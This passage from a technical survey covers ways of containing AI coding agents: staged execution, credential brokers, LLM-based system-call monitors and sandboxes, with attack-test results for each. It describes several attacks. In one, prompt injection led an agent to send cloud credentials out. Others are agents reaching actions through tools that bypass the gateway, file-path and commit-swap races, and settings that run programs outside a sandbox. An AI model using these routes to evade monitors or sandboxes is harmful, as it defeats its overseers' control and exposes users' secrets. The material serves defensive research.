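Moving the harness out also cut the median time to Claude's first output by about 60%, because a session no longer has to wait for a container it may not need.

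### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's Agentic Workflows use staged execution. They run an agent inside GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs such as testing code. Normally, all parts of such a job can read the same secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

The agent runs in its own container, and its internet traffic passes through a firewall. One trusted container holds the key for the language model and adds it to the agent's requests. Another starts the MCP servers and is the only container with their credentials. The agent can see the host's files because programming tasks need the host's compilers and other tools, but the file system is read-only and empty directories hide selected paths.

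The agent reads bug reports and code through a server that offers only read operations, so it cannot comment on a bug report through that server.

1. The agent calls a tool named `add_comment` with the text of the comment.
2. The server behind this tool checks the form of the call and adds it to a file. This server has no access to GitHub's programming interface, so it can't post anything.
3. The agent finishes, and the workflow uploads the file to GitHub's storage.
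4. A separate job with permission to write comments downloads the file. It checks that the workflow's author allowed this operation, enforces a limit on the number of operations, and removes unwanted content such as forbidden links.
5. The job builds the request and sends it to GitHub.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the operations to be sent only through this storage, which rules out routes such as a network connection or a shared folder. It also limits each job to the permissions its operations need. The specification lets the agent hold a read token, which is less strict than GitHub's aim of an agent with no secrets at all. If that token leaked, it could expose code in private repositories.

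The job also controls which item the comment goes to. By default, this is the bug report that triggered the workflow, and the job takes the report's number from trusted information about the run rather than from the agent's entry. The workflow's author can specify a different number, or write `*` to let the agent choose.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes how an agent can attach a text file to a new bug report by giving its path. The unprivileged server reads the file while the agent is still running, rejects symbolic and hard links, and records the file's contents in place of the path, so the privileged job that runs later has no name to resolve. If that job opened the path itself, the agent might trick it into reading something else. J2 handled the same problem with file names by protecting a copy of the name.

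By default, an agent can file at most one new bug report and post at most one comment per run. GitHub acknowledges that a manipulated agent can still write something plausible but inappropriate within these limits. A permitted comment can also leak information.

The main disadvantage of staging is that the agent doesn't see the results. Ostia's client received a descriptor and could use the file immediately, whereas here the agent receives an identifier confirming only that the server has recorded the call. To create a bug report and then comment on it, the agent has to use a temporary name, which the later job replaces with the real number. The agent can specify that an operation shouldn't run if an earlier one fails, but the job doesn't undo operations that have already succeeded. Staging suits tasks that end with a few changes, but not tasks in which every step depends on the result of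 the previous change.

### Research designs that bind the credential to one request

Several research systems go further in tying the use of a credential to a particular request.

**CapSeal.** In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a local broker with separate executors for web requests and for SSH, a protocol for running commands on another machine. An agent first asks for permission to perform a narrow kind of action. For a web request, the permission fixes the method, host and path. The executor limits the request's size, checks its body against a schema of permitted fields and their types, and rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies.

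Jin and colleagues call this a "constrained request constructor" to distinguish it from a general proxy, through which an agent could redirect requests or hide data in loosely checked fields. The difference is partly one of degree, since the agent still supplies the body, and a schema with one large free-text field would restrict what the agent can send very little.

For SSH, the broker runs the command itself from an approved template and limits its arguments and output. It also compares the remote machine's cryptographic key with the one recorded in the permission. If the host name led to the wrong machine, that machine could not prove that it had the right key.

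The CapSeal tests used prompts designed to make agents reveal a key for a web service. The key leaked in every trial with two baseline systems that gave it to the agent, and in none with CapSeal. No SSH key leaked under any system. Attempts to make agents use a credential for a forbidden purpose failed under all three systems. The tests therefore support the claim that CapSeal keeps secrets, but they provide no evidence that its constraints prevent misuse. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

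**SUDP.** Yu and colleagues designed a protocol in which a user approves one exact operation. The agent proposes an operation *o*, which specifies the action, its target, an expiry time and how often the broker may perform it. The broker adds a random number *r* that it will accept only once. The user's device displays the operation, and if the user approves, it signs the value

β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)).

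H is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of its input. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and the label is a fixed text that keeps the signature from being valid in another context. Before acting, the broker computes β again from the operation it received. If anyone changed the operation after the user approved it, H(*o*) is different and the signature doesn't match. The approval also carries a key for unlocking the stored credential, so someone who steals only the broker's stored data can't use the credential.

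The signature protects only what *o* contains. Yu and colleagues therefore require *o* to include every detail that affects what the operation is allowed to do, and the device must display all of it. After approval, the agent must not be able to supply anything else that matters. If the operation uses outside content, such as a file, *o* must include the content's hash.

In a test with a simulated signing device, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds per call, not counting the much longer time a person needs to read and approve a request. Users can approve repeated operations for a limited period, but the approval then covers requests they haven't seen individually.

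*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker for changes to cloud systems. A separate service reviews a proposed change and issues a signed certificate for it. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate and that the certificate is still valid and unused. It also compares the system's current state with the state recorded during the review, and refuses the request if they differ too much. For example, the broker rejects an agent's approved request to open a port for part of a network if an administrator has since removed that part.

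If all the checks pass, the broker obtains a temporary credential for that change. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the minimum there. Amazon's permissions can't always restrict details such as the port number, so a proxy checks those in the request.

He and Yu tested the broker against nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and it rejected every unauthorised change. The typical delay was 28 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud. Checking the current state took 43% of that time on Kubernetes and 62% on Amazon's cloud.

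### What a gateway needs to inherit Ostia's advantages

Ostia's client could not skip the check or change a request once it had been checked, and the broker could choose a safe way to open each file. An agent gateway has the same advantages only under four conditions.

| Condition | How Ostia meets it | How an agent gateway can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no other route | Kernel module blocks direct calls | Network rules, and removal of tools that bypass the gateway |
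| The agent holds no usable credential | Client process runs without privileges | Vault or broker that the agent's code can't read |
| The request that runs is the one checked | Broker works from its own copy | Executor builds the request from the checked values |
| The broker resolves names | Broker opens the file safely and passes a descriptor | Broker chooses the target or specifies an exact version |

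#### No other route

Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent runtimes, the programs that run a model and its tools. When the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools were still available, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that looks for such overlapping tools in a runtime's settings. A stronger remedy is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.

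*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes similar network rules for agents that manage Kubernetes systems. The agent can connect only to the gateway, the language model and the DNS service. It can't reach the Kubernetes API server, which carries out changes, so it has to go through tool servers that hold the credentials. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works.

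Even a designer who intends to cover every route can miss some. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son built with the gateway in its kernel. Agents run as programs in WebAssembly, a portable format that the system can confine. In an earlier version of the paper, Son claimed that the gateway covered each of 123 routes. Son withdrew that claim in July 2026 and published a new count from a test program that lists the routes and how the system controls each one.

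| Kind of route | Total | Checked | No check needed | Reaches a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from other programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten routes that need no check either return only harmless information or use no protected resource. The six gaps are system calls for storing and fetching data and for exchanging messages. A WebAssembly agent can't make system calls directly, so the gaps mainly affect programs that run outside the WebAssembly sandbox. If an attacker can reach one of the gaps, the checks on the other 43 routes don't stop the attack.

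The corrected count shows why coverage must be measured rather than inferred from the design. Placing the gateway in the kernel made it hard to tamper with but did not ensure that every call reached it. The corrected count is itself limited to the routes that Son's test program lists.

The gateway can make the wrong decision even about calls it checks. Anima OS partly relies on a language model to recognise dangerous calls. In a test with 101 calls, the gateway allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

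#### No usable credential

If the agent can read a credential for a remote service, it has another way to reach that service without going through the gateway. aiAuthZ's placeholders help because a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to use.

Removing credentials from the agent may not be enough if it can reach other accounts with the same rights. He and Yu therefore require the cloud service to accept changes only from the broker's identity and from separate emergency accounts for people. Their 1,000-case tests assume that administrators have set this up correctly.

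The remote service can also enforce some rules itself. In Podala Narasimha's example, the Kubernetes API server blocks agent accounts from deleting running applications or reducing them to zero copies. The rule still applies if an agent steals a token for one of these accounts and contacts the server directly.

#### The checked request is the one that runs

A gateway that works from its own copy of a tool call avoids J2's race over arguments in shared memory. But it can still check one request and cause another if it interprets the text differently from the service. Suppose an agent's request contains the field `repository` twice, first as `docs` and then as `payroll`. If the gateway reads the first value and the service reads the second, the gateway approves a change to the documentation, but the service changes the payroll code.

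An executor avoids this by writing a new request with a single `repository` field. Yu and colleagues deal with a related problem by requiring one standard encoding for each operation. Without it, two different operations might produce the same text, so a signature for one would be valid for the other.

#### The broker resolves names

Governed MCP shows that running inside the kernel doesn't solve this problem either. Its gateway checks a file path as text, and the tool looks up the file afterwards. Son acknowledges that the file can change in between if the agent does several things at once, but leaves these races out of the threat model. J2 had the same weakness in 2003. For local files, a gateway can avoid this weakness by opening them safely (for example, with `openat2`) and giving the tool a descriptor or the contents.

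#### The size of the trusted code

An agent gateway can meet these conditions, remove the agent from the trusted code, and still have a much larger trusted computing base than Ostia. The Sovereign Execution Broker has about 4,200 lines of code, more than all of Ostia's trusted code. It also depends on a database, separate services that issue and revoke certificates, and the cloud provider's access controls.

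### When the remote service resolves the name

A gateway can hold the only credential and send exactly the request it checked, yet cause an operation it did not approve. This can happen when merging code. Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, each recording a version of the files. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work. A pull request proposes merging the changes on one branch into another, usually the main branch.

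Suppose a gateway may merge pull requests that pass certain checks.

1. Pull request 42 proposes merging the branch `fix-typo`. The branch points to commit A, which corrects a spelling mistake.
2. The agent asks the gateway to merge pull request 42. The gateway examines commit A and approves.
3. The author of the pull request adds commit B, which contains code that steals passwords. The branch now points to B.
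4. The gateway sends the request "merge pull request 42" with its own credential.
5. The code-hosting service looks up the branch and merges everything up to commit B.

The request stayed the same, including the number 42, just as descriptor 7 stayed the same when the mail program's connection changed. The gateway approved a name, and the service later determined what the name referred to. Although the gateway makes the call itself, it is in the same position as a filter for data held by the remote service.

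Staging can lengthen the delay between review and action. GitHub offers merging as an experimental operation, limited by default to one pull request per run, and performs it after policy checks. If those checks run in the later job, they happen closer to the merge than the agent's review did. But the later job may then check a different commit from the one the agent reviewed, and someone could still add another commit before the merge.

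The gateway could look up the branch again immediately before merging. The Sovereign Execution Broker does something similar when it compares a cloud system's current state with the reviewed state. In a simulated workload with other changes under way, its strictest setting rejected 4.2% of requests because something had changed. Checking again catches earlier changes, but the state can still change in the short interval between the check and the operation. J2 had the same problem when it resolved a path again. Cloud services can also return outdated information, as He and Yu acknowledge.

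The gap closes if the request names the expected commit: "merge pull request 42 only if its latest commit is A". The service has to compare the commits and merge as one operation. If the branch points to B, the service refuses, and the gateway has to examine the new version. This works because, as with `openat2`, the component that resolves the name also enforces the condition. It also follows SUDP's rule about outside content, because Git computes a commit's identifier as a hash of its contents and history.

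The gateway must name the commit it examined. If it looks up the latest commit just before sending the request, it will name B and approve the change it was supposed to detect. Naming A pins only the branch being merged. The main branch may have changed since the tests ran, so nobody has tested the combined code, or a reviewer may have withdrawn approval. Each of these changes needs its own condition in the request or a rule that the service enforces during the merge.

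If a service doesn't accept such conditions, the gateway can sometimes make its own protected copy. It could create a branch at commit A that only the gateway can change, then merge from that branch. For other operations, it can replace a changeable name with what the name stood for during the check. If the gateway approves an email to `team@example.com`, someone could add an outsider to that mailing list before the mail server delivers the message. The gateway can keep the outsider from receiving it by looking up the members, checking them, and sending the message to their individual addresses.

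## Filtering the programs that an agent starts

Unlike a request to merge pull request 42, a request to run a command often doesn't describe the whole operation. Suppose a coding agent asks its gateway to run `make test`. The gateway checks those two words and starts the command. `make` then reads instructions from a file in the project, starts a compiler and runs the tests, and the gateway returns the output. Each of these programs can open files, contact other machines and start further programs. Anyone who can edit the project can change what `make test` does.

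The agent delegates the tool call to the gateway, but the gateway doesn't control the system calls made by the programs it starts. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) counted an average of 28,167 system calls that needed a security decision for each reported bug an agent worked on. In one of their tests, a tool named `validate_patch` checks a code change, as described, but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file of group passwords. Neither the tool call nor its output shows the deletion.

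Stricter checks on the text of commands don't solve this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a project that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A filter in the operating system applies to the running program rather than to the command's text. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a system in which a guard checks a command's text before it runs, and a sandbox then restricts which files and connections the command can use.

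### Claude Code's command sandbox

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a developer's own machine. It originally asked the user to approve most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox for shell commands that also covers any scripts and programs they start. Anthropic's current documentation gives these defaults:

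| Resource | What a sandboxed command can do |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Read the entire computer, except certain directories |
| Writing files | Write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds |
| Settings and code that Claude Code or Git loads | Never write to protected files, even inside a writable directory |
| Network | Connect only through a proxy, to hosts that the user has allowed |

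The third rule exists because a command that could edit Claude Code's settings could add a program for Claude Code to run later, outside the sandbox.

The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which restrict what a process can reach. On Linux, protected files are mounted read-only. The kernel applies that restriction to whatever file a name resolves to, so a program cannot bypass it by swapping a link after a check, as it could under J2. A sandboxed command on Linux has no network connection of its own and delegates network access to the proxy outside the sandbox, which connects for it.

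Within these limits, Claude Code can run commands without asking. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%, but doesn't explain how it measured this. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 showed why user approval is not enough. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could stop such an attack, because the user had given the instruction. The default settings still let commands read credential files, so unless the user restricts reading, the network rule must stop commands from sending the credentials out.

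The sandbox also has several gaps in its coverage, which users or administrators have to close:

- It is off by default, and if it can't start, commands run without it unless a setting forbids this.
- Claude's built-in file tools, local MCP servers and some helper programs run outside it.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. A rule that already permits the command, such as `curl *`, also approves the second attempt without a prompt.

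Other coding agents vary widely in how they restrict commands. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Google's Gemini CLI included operating-system sandboxes, while OpenCode relied on permission rules and analysis of each command's text.

### AgentBouncer: a language model as the monitor

Fixed limits can't express every useful policy. The file `~/.bashrc` contains commands that run whenever the user opens a shell. An agent may need to edit it to install a program, but not to correct a README file. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes another Linux sandbox for agents, notes that policies need a supervisor process if they depend on values known only at runtime. AgentBouncer is such a supervisor, and it uses a language model to make its hardest decisions.

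1. A seccomp filter pauses system calls that involve files, network connections or processes, and passes them to AgentBouncer. The tools run in a container, and AgentBouncer runs outside it.
2. AgentBouncer reduces each call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write.
3. It looks for the same request among the model's earlier decisions in this run. If there is none, it checks a fixed profile of 60 permitted patterns, which cover things like system programs and shared libraries. Last, it checks whether the model has approved a whole folder that contains the resource.
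4. If nothing matches, AgentBouncer asks the language model, called the arbiter. The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request.
5. An allowed call proceeds. A denied call fails with a permission error, and the agent receives a note about it when the tool finishes.

The arbiter judges whether the task needs the request and whether the request is safe. It must deny an unsafe request, however necessary it seems, and allow a safe one that the task clearly needs. When the need is less obvious, the arbiter has to be more certain that the request is safe.

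Network connections need different treatment because a system call shows only an address and a port, so installing a package can look the same as sending stolen data. AgentBouncer therefore allows connections only within the machine or to its own proxy. The proxy decrypts each web request and submits the request's address and contents for a decision.

#### The test and its results

Joos and Pradel took 85 malicious goals, such as stealing a file or opening a remote connection for an attacker. They delivered each goal in four ways: through text in the task description, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, or code in the project that ran during normal work. This gave 340 attacks. During each attack, the agent was trying to fix a bug from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from GitHub with tests for the solutions. The agent and the arbiter both used the model GPT-5.6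 Luna.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Drift: a model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model judges each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews events afterwards and kills processes | 33.82% | 76.47% |
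| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile, without the arbiter | 0.00% | 8.24% |

LlamaGuard-Tool stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most tool calls, which left the agent hardly able to work. Drift missed every attack through a malicious tool, a planted script or project code because it did not monitor what happened while a tool ran. AgentSentinel did, but in 24 attacks it killed the process only after the damage was complete.

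Without the arbiter (last row), the profile stopped every attack but also blocked the agent from writing its changes to the project.

Most of AgentBouncer's 36 failures involved actions that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The arbiter doesn't receive the text that a program writes, and 5 of the 20 attacks that put malicious code in `~/.bashrc` succeeded. Two failures came from stored decisions. In one, the arbiter approved a harmless read and extended the approval to everything under `/sys`, which included the attacker's target.

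However, stored decisions keep the added cost and time low. Only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions per task went to the arbiter, which took about 3.3 seconds each time. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending nearly all of them would have cost about $13 and taken about 25.5 hours per task. AgentBouncer added $0.0036 and 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost.

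#### Changing a request while the arbiter decides

If AgentBouncer lets a program's original call continue, it is vulnerable to the race described in the Linux man-pages for seccomp user notification. For example, while the arbiter is checking a request to read `/tmp/notes.txt`, another thread could change the path to `/root/.aws/credentials`. If the arbiter takes 3.3 seconds, an attacker has more than 100,000 times as long to make the change as was usual in the container tests described earlier.

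Joos and Pradel don't discuss this race or report any attempt to exploit it, so the 10.59% figure doesn't estimate how AgentBouncer would perform against a program written to do so. They write that allowed calls proceed as usual, which suggests that the program's own call continues. But AgentBouncer needs Linux 5.14, which improved descriptor passing, so it may open some files itself, though they don't say so.

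They do consider a slower change, in which an attacker overwrites a script after the arbiter has approved running it. AgentBouncer would reuse its stored decision and let the new version run, but the script's later system calls would still need approval. This requirement would also limit the damage from stolen credentials, because the program would still have to get them past the proxy.

AgentBouncer could use delegation to close the race for files, opening them itself as Ostia's broker does. It couldn't start programs this way, because a broker that calls `execve` replaces itself with the new program. The network rule needs protection from this race too, since a program also keeps the address for a connection in its memory. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict limits, uses a firewall rule that rejects any traffic the agent's user account sends without going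 through the proxy. This rule also covers programs the agent starts, and they can't get around it by changing an argument in memory.

### Kairos: deciding before an effect becomes permanent

AgentBouncer has to decide whether to allow each call before it runs, but the first step of an attack may look like ordinary work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a project by following an online guide written by an attacker. One step in the guide is to install a Git hook, a script that Git runs at certain moments, such as before each commit. Many projects use hooks legitimately, so a monitor that blocked them all would also block useful work.

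Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine. A process on the host performs every operation on the project's files, and a proxy handles every web request. When the agent installs the hook, it goes through the following steps:

1. The host process writes the hook to a separate layer on top of the project. Programs in the virtual machine use the combined version, but the original files stay unchanged.
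2. Kairos checks the write against its policy, which can release it, refuse it or defer the decision. Since the hook came from an untrusted source, the policy defers it.
3. The agent continues and makes a commit, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send a private key to the attacker, and the policy refuses the request.
4. A language model reviews the held write together with what happened afterwards, and rejects it.
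5. Kairos discards the hook and tells the agent. If the model had approved it, Kairos would have copied it into the project.

The policy checks whether a rule forbids the action, whether the values that control it (such as a recipient or web address) came from a trusted source, and whether its data may go to that destination. It refuses forbidden actions and releases permitted actions that pass the other two checks. The language model decides only the remaining cases and can't overrule a refusal.

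Kairos can hold a web request that changes something and give the agent a placeholder reply. It can't hold a request for information, because the agent needs the answer to continue, so the model has to decide at once. Discarding an action also doesn't erase it from the agent's context. Holding a request also gives the remote service's data more time to change before the request is sent, as in the pull request example.

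#### Results without the virtual machine

Hempel and colleagues used three benchmarks. AgentDojo has everyday tasks in areas such as banking, AgentDyn has tasks whose steps the agent must work out as it goes, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its instructions to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Kairos | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with Kairos |
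|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

When Kairos refused every action that the policy would have deferred, it completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks, and any increase in the number of attacks it stopped was within normal variation. Holding those actions for review therefore doubled the useful work. The loss from refusing them was greater on AgentDyn, where tasks completed during attacks fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on the deferred actions.

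These benchmarks only simulate tools, so there was no virtual machine boundary to test. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for Kairos to evaluate. The results support its decision method, but they don't show how well it handles a compiler or test run whose effects aren't visible in the tool call. Kairos and AgentBouncer were tested against different attacks, so their success rates can't be compared.

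#### Filtering, delegation or a third kind?

Kairos uses delegation, because programs in the virtual machine can't change the project or contact a server themselves. The host process and the proxy do this for them. Both filtering and delegating sandboxes can hold back an effect and decide later whether to allow it. GitHub's staged execution is also delegation with a late decision. TxBox's transactions are closer to filtering with a late decision, because the program makes its own system calls.

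### The case for filtering

A filter acts on what programs do, regardless of what the tool call contained, and it can block one operation without stopping the whole tool. In the tests without attacks, AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one operation in 3.42% of tool calls, but only 0.25% of tool calls failed as a result. Programs can often continue after a denial. For example, if `ls` can't look up the names of file owners, it shows their numeric IDs. With AgentSpec, whose rules for tool calls included a ban on running Python, 25.87% of harmless tool calls failed.

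Filtering also works with programs that weren't written for the sandbox. Claude Code, for example, filters access to files but delegates network connections to a proxy. Compilers and test programs can use permitted files as usual. But most database drivers and plain `ssh` don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to a host that the user has allowed. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, which removes its protection entirely.

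Delegation can support unmodified programs too, but the broker must then handle far more operations. In Kairos, as in *Names Are Not Objects*, these include every read and write of the project's files. Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation, which Hempel and colleagues consider negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. That is reasonable for a few edits, but a build with 10,000 operations on project files would take about 19 seconds longer.

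Filters are weakest when an operation's effect depends on a remote service. A system call that sends encrypted data doesn't show whether the program is downloading a library or merging a pull request. AgentBouncer and Claude Code both filter local operations but use a proxy for the network. Only a proxy that decrypts the traffic, as AgentBouncer's does, can check what a request would do on the remote service.

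## A broker for coding agents tested against simpler designs

In October 2026, Daniel Commey ran the same 74 attacks against a delegating sandbox for coding agents and several simpler designs. Commey built the sandbox, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), for macOS and describes it in *Names Are Not Objects*. The paper cites Ostia as an earlier system that delegated sensitive calls the way ZTAC's broker does.

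ZTAC let 2 of the attacks succeed, compared with 56 for an allowlist combined with a command sandbox, modelled on the protections in current coding agents. Delegation explains only part of this difference, because ZTAC also has stricter rules and prompts a person to approve sensitive requests.

### Checking the object instead of its name

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed many attacks on coding agents in which a check approved a name that led to something unexpected. For example, six coding assistants wrote to a project file that was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory, and their approval prompts showed the link's name. In another case, an agent could freely use `git show`, which normally just displays past changes. But one of its options writes to a file, and an attacker could use it to replace Git's settings so that the next `git diff` ran the attacker's program.

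Commey calls whatever an operation finally acts on its "object", and describes five ways in which a name and an object can come apart:

| What the check examines | What determines the effect |
|---|---|
| A path | The file that the kernel opens |
| A command | What the program does with all its options |
| A request to run Git in a folder | Settings in that folder that make Git start other programs |
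| The path of a file that the agent writes | Which tools will later run or obey that file |
| An approved request | What the request refers to when the agent uses the approval |

Paths are the oldest case, familiar from J2. Files that other tools run later are a particular problem for coding agents. For example, an editor may run a task from a project's settings when the developer opens the folder. If an agent wrote that task, the task runs with the developer's rights, outside the agent's sandbox.

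Lengthening a list of forbidden names can still leave a protected file readable. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) classifies fifteen ways a coding agent could read a protected file in one installation. Neither the agent's permission rules nor its sandbox covered five of them, even after Roy had expanded the list of forbidden commands and paths from 14 rules to 586 over four revisions.

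ZTAC therefore finds the object first, checks it against the policy, and then makes sure that the operation uses that object.

### An agent with no direct access

Commey assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the program around it and any code the agent writes, and may also have planted files in the project. Commey also assumes that the broker, the kernel and the person who reviews requests are trustworthy.

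The agent runs in a "cell", a group of processes confined by Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. It can load system libraries, run its own program, read its signing key and connect to the broker's socket. It can't open the project's files, make network connections or start other programs, but it can still look up information about files anywhere on the machine, such as whether a file exists and its size.

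The agent therefore needs the broker even to read a source file or contact its language model. Commey recommends that the broker also add the key for the model service, so the key never enters the cell.

### From a request to a signed record

Suppose a project contains a link named `config.txt` that points to `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. When the agent sends a request to read `config.txt`, the broker handles it in six stages.

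1. **Authenticate.** The broker verifies the agent's signature and checks that the request is recent and that it hasn't seen it before. This prevents other programs on the machine from making requests in the agent's name.
2. **Resolve.** The broker follows the link and finds that the file is `.env`. It also notes the file's inode number, which identifies the file itself, whatever its name.
3. **Decide.** The broker compares `.env` with the policy, which can allow a request, deny it or require approval. Reading `.env` requires approval.
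4. **Gate.** The broker holds the request and shows the reviewer "read .env". If the reviewer approves, the agent sends the request again with the number of the approval.
5. **Execute.** The broker opens the file, confirms its inode number and returns the contents.
6. **Record.** The broker signs a log entry with the result. It has already written another entry before opening the file, so an operation can't run without leaving a record.

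Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. Someone could still cut entries off the end undetected, unless the agent or an administrator has kept a hash or receipt from one of the missing entries.

The default policy has 26 rules for paths. It requires approval for reading or writing files that probably contain passwords or keys, and for writing files that other tools may run. It forbids direct writes to Git's own folder. It allows access to every other file in the project, so a sensitive file is unprotected if no rule covers it.

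Commands and web requests go through the same stages. The policy allows Git commands that display information or stage changes (select them for the next commit), but requires approval for commands that change the project's history. It refuses options that could make Git write to other files or start programs. For web requests, the broker checks the host and port and searches the request for passwords and keys in common formats. It follows a redirect only if the policy lets the agent contact the new address without approval.

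### Opening the file without a race

ZTAC resolves links before it checks a path, as Anthropic also advises for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. This still leaves a race, because the path can change after the check and before the file is opened. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) introduces one remedy, `os.Root`, a feature of the Go programming language's standard library that safely opens files inside a chosen directory.

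ZTAC opens the path one component at a time, much as Garfinkel described in 2003, but a step fails if the component is a symbolic link. The broker has already followed all legitimate links, so any link it finds now must have been added since. It then compares the file's inode number with the one from the resolve stage and reads the contents only if the two numbers match.

To write a file, the broker creates a temporary file in the directory it has reached and renames it over the old one. If an attacker has put a link there, the new file replaces the link instead of being written to its target. But the broker compares the old file and replaces it in two separate system calls, so another program could make a change between them. ZTAC handles one request at a time and prevents the programs it starts from leaving processes behind, so no program from the agent is running then. The developer's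 editor might be running, and ZTAC doesn't protect against changes from such programs.

Commey tested one race with a Python script that tried to leave a process running in the background. The process would replace a project folder with a link to the home directory while the agent was reading a file through that folder. There were ten trials in each configuration, with a window of 2.8 seconds for each read:

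| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Direct access | 10 |
| Full ZTAC | 0 |
| ZTAC without opening paths one component at a time | 0 |
| ZTAC without the ban on starting processes | 0 |
| ZTAC without either protection | 10 |

With the ban lifted, the hostile process could run during the read, and the broker still opened files safely. This supports Garfinkel and colleagues' argument that a broker can avoid races because it controls how it opens a file. Ten trials can't rule out an attack that rarely succeeds, and they covered only swapped directories.

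### Approvals that stop working when something changes

An approval in ZTAC is valid for one agent, one tool, one exact set of arguments and one resolved object. It works once and expires after ten minutes. When the agent presents it, the broker resolves the request again and compares the result with what the reviewer saw. If `config.txt` resolved to a harmless file during the review and now resolves to `.env`, the approval no longer matches.

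For a Git commit, the approval also covers the current commit, the branch and the staged changes. The agent therefore can't get approval for a spelling correction and then add a malicious file before committing. This prevents a local version of the problem that arises when someone adds a commit to a pull request after its review. The protection is weaker for operations such as merging, because the approval doesn't cover every branch that the command might use.

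*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar design, in which each approval can be used only once and becomes invalid if the target or the task's state changes.

ZTAC also avoids some unnecessary prompts. If the agent creates a file that looks like a secret key, perhaps for a test, it can read the file back without approval as long as the contents haven't changed.

### Filtering the programs that the broker starts

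The broker starts every program under a Seatbelt profile that it generates from the same path rules. If a Python script tries to open `.env`, the kernel denies access.

ZTAC combines the two designs. The agent delegates its operations to the broker, while programs make their own system calls and the kernel filters them. A program can use ordinary project files directly, but it has no network access and can't contact the broker or start other programs. It also can't ask for approval, so the kernel denies anything the broker would have held for review.

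This works only if both sets of rules mean the same thing. Commey compared them in 52 cases, including unusual capitalisation and overlapping rules. All the results were as intended, including three deliberate differences between the two sets.

Hard links need a separate check because a hard link is a second name for the same file, and Seatbelt's rules match a file only by the name a program uses. Before starting a program, the broker scans the project and refuses the command if any file has more than one name. This also blocks commands in some harmless projects, such as some copies of Git repositories on the same machine.

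Settings stored in a project can make Git start other programs. The broker overrides 14 of these settings, but a project can define others with arbitrary names. Seatbelt stops the programs that those other settings would start.

### Results on 74 attacks

The test used a small Python project with a password in `.env`. A private key was stored outside the project, another agent had its own workspace, and local servers recorded everything they received. Each attack had its own success criterion, such as a secret appearing in a server's log or a change to a file outside the project. An attack counted as "held for review" if it had not succeeded and a request was waiting for a reviewer who never answered.

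The allowlist checked the text of paths, the names of Git commands and the addresses of servers. The command sandbox let programs read anything on the machine, but they could write only to the project and a temporary folder and had no network access. Neither design included human approval or confined the agent itself. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

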